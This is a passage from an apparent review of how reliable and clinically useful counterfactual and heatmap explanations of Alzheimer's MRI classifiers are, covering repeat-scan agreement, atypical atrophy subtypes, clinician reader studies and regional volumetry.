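If a patient has two scans on the same day, any difference between the resulting maps is error. There seem to be no published measurements of this kind for counterfactual difference maps. The closest evidence is Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' comparison of masks from different visits by the same patient. These masks had a similarity of 0.94, but masks from different patients already scored 0.80, so much of the agreement between a patient's two masks comes from what all patients share.

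Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, made the same comparison with functional MRI, which measures brain activity. Their model predicted scores on two cognitive tests from the connections between brain areas. To explain a prediction, they deleted the connections of each of seven brain systems in turn and recorded how much the predicted score changed. They ranked the systems for each person and correlated the rankings.

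| Rankings compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one scanning session | 0.95 |
| Same person, different visits | 0.61–0.62 |
| Different people | 0.46–0.47 |

Testing only within a session would have made the explanations look almost perfectly reliable. Across visits, about three quarters of the agreement also appeared between different people. Only the remaining agreement, about 0.15, was specific to the person.

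Some of the drop between visits may reflect real brain changes, because the median gap was two years. The comparison across visits also lacked the correction for scanning protocol that the within-session data had. And the predictor was weak, explaining only 5–9% of the variation in test scores, so it may have learned little about individuals. Still, the study provides the right baseline, which is that a patient's repeat map should resemble their first map more than it resembles someone else's.

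Small individual differences make this hard to achieve. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between people. If patients' true losses at a voxel vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the error is 0.05, the ICC is

0.02² / (0.02² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.14

By contrast, *FastSurfer* (2019), which presents software for measuring brain structures, reports an ICC above 0.99 for hippocampal volume in 20 people scanned twice within a short time. For cortical thickness, the ICC was at least 0.78 in every region. These measurements set a high standard for a map that is supposed to show how much tissue a patient has lost.

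An easier test is to make small changes to a scan and check whether the map stays the same. *Evaluating Explainability* recommends adding noise and slight rotations and shifts, which imitate a patient moving in the scanner, and calls such consistency the first step towards a good explanation. But a map can pass this test and still be wrong. For most networks in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, heatmaps of brain-tumour scans made before and after adding noise correlated at 0.85–0.98. Yet less than 4% of the heat in the convolutional networks' maps fell inside the tumour.

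### Patients whose atrophy is not typical

Alzheimer's damages different brains in different patterns. In 2011, Murray and colleagues examined 889 brains after death and classed 11% of them as hippocampal-sparing, because the tau tangles were concentrated in the cortex and relatively scarce in the hippocampus. In another 14%, the damage was concentrated in the hippocampus and nearby structures. People with the hippocampal-sparing form tend to fall ill younger, and their first symptoms are more often trouble with language, vision or behaviour than with memory.

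A generator may draw the common pattern of tissue loss onto patients whose hippocampus is largely spared. Suppose that 85% of patients lose 1 unit of tissue from the hippocampus and 0.5 from the parietal cortex, while the other 15%, the hippocampal-sparing patients, lose 0.1 and 1.2. The average losses are 0.865 and 0.605. If a hippocampal-sparing patient received the average map, it would show almost nine times the patient's actual hippocampal loss and only about half of the parietal loss.

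The risk is greatest when the generator redraws a healthy scan as AD, because little in that scan indicates which form the person would develop. This may be why Arudkar and colleagues' average map from healthy to diseased showed only one of their two planted deformations. A patient's scan contains evidence of where tissue has been lost, so a map from AD to normal is more likely to fit the individual. The personal disease maps made with diffusion models go from AD to normal, but a generator trained on few hippocampal-sparing patients could still enlarge a hippocampus of normal size.

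Most of these models were probably trained on few hippocampal-sparing patients. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that ADNI selected people whose main symptom was memory loss, which may bias the cohort towards hippocampal atrophy. In their study, the masks covered only the hippocampus, the amygdala and part of the temporal lobe. A classifier that relies on those regions may miss a hippocampal-sparing patient, and a map of its decision would then explain why it classified the scan as normal.

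*Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2018) found that heatmap relevance was concentrated in the temporal lobe in some patients and extended further into the cortex in others. This difference could reflect subtypes, but without repeat scans or retrained networks it could equally be noise. The published tests of LEAR, VA-GAN and ICAM do not report results by subtype. Researchers could test whether maps fit individual patients by selecting AD patients whose hippocampal volume is normal for their age. If the maps fit, the generator should add almost no tissue to the hippocampus in these patients.

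### Whether explanations help clinicians

A map with some errors could still improve a doctor's decisions. In the most direct test of counterfactual images, Singla and colleagues showed radiology residents a classifier's decisions on chest X-rays with no explanation, with a heatmap, or with counterfactual images from one of two generators. Only the counterfactuals from the team's own generator significantly improved the residents' self-rated understanding of the decision compared with no explanation. Arudkar and colleagues cite this as evidence that counterfactuals are more clinically relevant than other explanations, but residents who feel they understand a decision better may not diagnose any better.

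*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested whether readers could tell right predictions from wrong ones. Two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 predictions, half of them false alarms, on a five-point scale. They saw each prediction once with ordinary heatmaps and once with an animation that morphed the X-ray into its counterfactual. The animation raised confidence by 0.15 points for correct predictions and by 0.04 for false alarms, and only the first increase was statistically significant. This doesn't show that counterfactuals help readers spot errors, because the 0.11-point gap between the two increases could easily be due to chance. The standard error of that gap is about 0.09 if both radiologists rated every prediction.

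*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), which introduced the animations, includes comments from one reader, who found the animations more intuitive than heatmaps and was usually more confident that the model was using the right feature. In some cases, however, the model correctly predicted a mass but missed others that were large. A doctor who looked only where the animation changed would have missed them too.

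Explanations are most needed when a model is wrong. In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. The clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. A deliberately biased model, for example one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the fall without heatmaps. A sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them.

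*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a more favourable result. Among radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays, those who saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions did 4.7 percentage points better than those who saw only the predictions. A lesion has a definite location, so a heatmap can show a radiologist where to look, and the radiologist can check whether a lesion is there. The diffuse thinning of Alzheimer's is much harder to confirm by eye.

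*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% with the answer and a heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not significant. Across the review, attribution maps more often improved clinicians' opinions of a system than their decisions.

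There is even less evidence for dementia, and no reader study seems to have tested counterfactual difference maps. Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, interviewed four radiologists and two neurologists about several kinds of explanation. The radiologists found heatmaps of limited use and preferred a written list of abnormal regions, which matched how they report scans. The study did not measure whether the explanations made diagnoses more accurate. An older experiment by Chagué and colleagues tested this with maps of the weights in a linear classifier, and found that the maps improved the performance of junior radiologists but not senior ones.

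### A map as a pointer to something to measure

Defenders of the maps can accept most of this and still find them useful. A map can be wrong about how much tissue a patient has lost and still show the reader which region to measure in the original scan. The measurement would expose a false lead, so an unreliable map would waste time but not lead to a wrong diagnosis.

This requires a measurement that is independent of the generator and a suitable standard for comparison. Singh and colleagues use a *w*-score:

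*w* = (measured value − expected value) / standard deviation

The expected value is what a regression on healthy people predicts for someone of the same age, sex and brain size, scanned at the same magnet strength. The standard deviation measures how widely healthy people vary around that prediction. A woman whose hippocampus measures 2.6 cubic centimetres, with a predicted volume of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.35, has a *w*-score of about −2.3.

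A low score somewhere in the brain is not unusual, however. If scores follow a normal distribution, a healthy person has a 2.3% chance of scoring below −2 in any one region, and so would have about two such regions out of 100 on average. If a map highlighted one of them, it would seem to have found a real abnormality. Singh and colleagues' written reports therefore list a region only if its volume, its cortical thickness and the classifier's relevance there are all abnormal. This should reduce false leads, but the three measures are not independent, because they come from the same scan. If the patient moved during the scan, blurring could make the cortex appear thinner in the image, which could affect both the thickness measurement and the classifier. A second scan or another kind of test would be a better check.

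Measuring a brain region can also make a map that points to it unnecessary. In *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe* (Persson, Rhodius‐Meester and colleagues, 2025), two neuroradiologists rated shrinkage around the hippocampus in 366 patients at a memory clinic. For half of the patients, each radiologist also saw the hippocampal volume measured by automatic software, as a percentile for age and sex. The table shows how well each method separated people with dementia from people who had noticed a decline but did not have measurable impairment.

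| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Radiologist's rating | 0.76 |
| Radiologist's rating with the software's result | 0.79 |
| Software's result alone | 0.85 |

The improvement from 0.76 to 0.79 was not significant, and the software alone was significantly better than the radiologists who could see its result. Persson and colleagues suggest that the radiologists' long experience made them less likely to be influenced by a new method. In patients over 65, however, the software's result raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.79. But hippocampal volume barely separated Alzheimer's from other causes of impairment, with an AUC of 0.60.

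Software can measure the hippocampus and about a hundred other brain regions in every patient, so a map that points to the hippocampus adds nothing in a clinic that already uses such software. A map could help by drawing attention to a pattern across several regions, or to an area that a standard report leaves out, but its accuracy is least certain in these cases. Researchers could test whether it helps by giving every reader the scan, the classifier's diagnosis and the regional measurements, and giving a random half of the readers the map as well. The cases would need to include wrong diagnoses by the classifier and patients with hippocampal-sparing Alzheimer's, because otherwise a map that suits only typical patients could appear to work.
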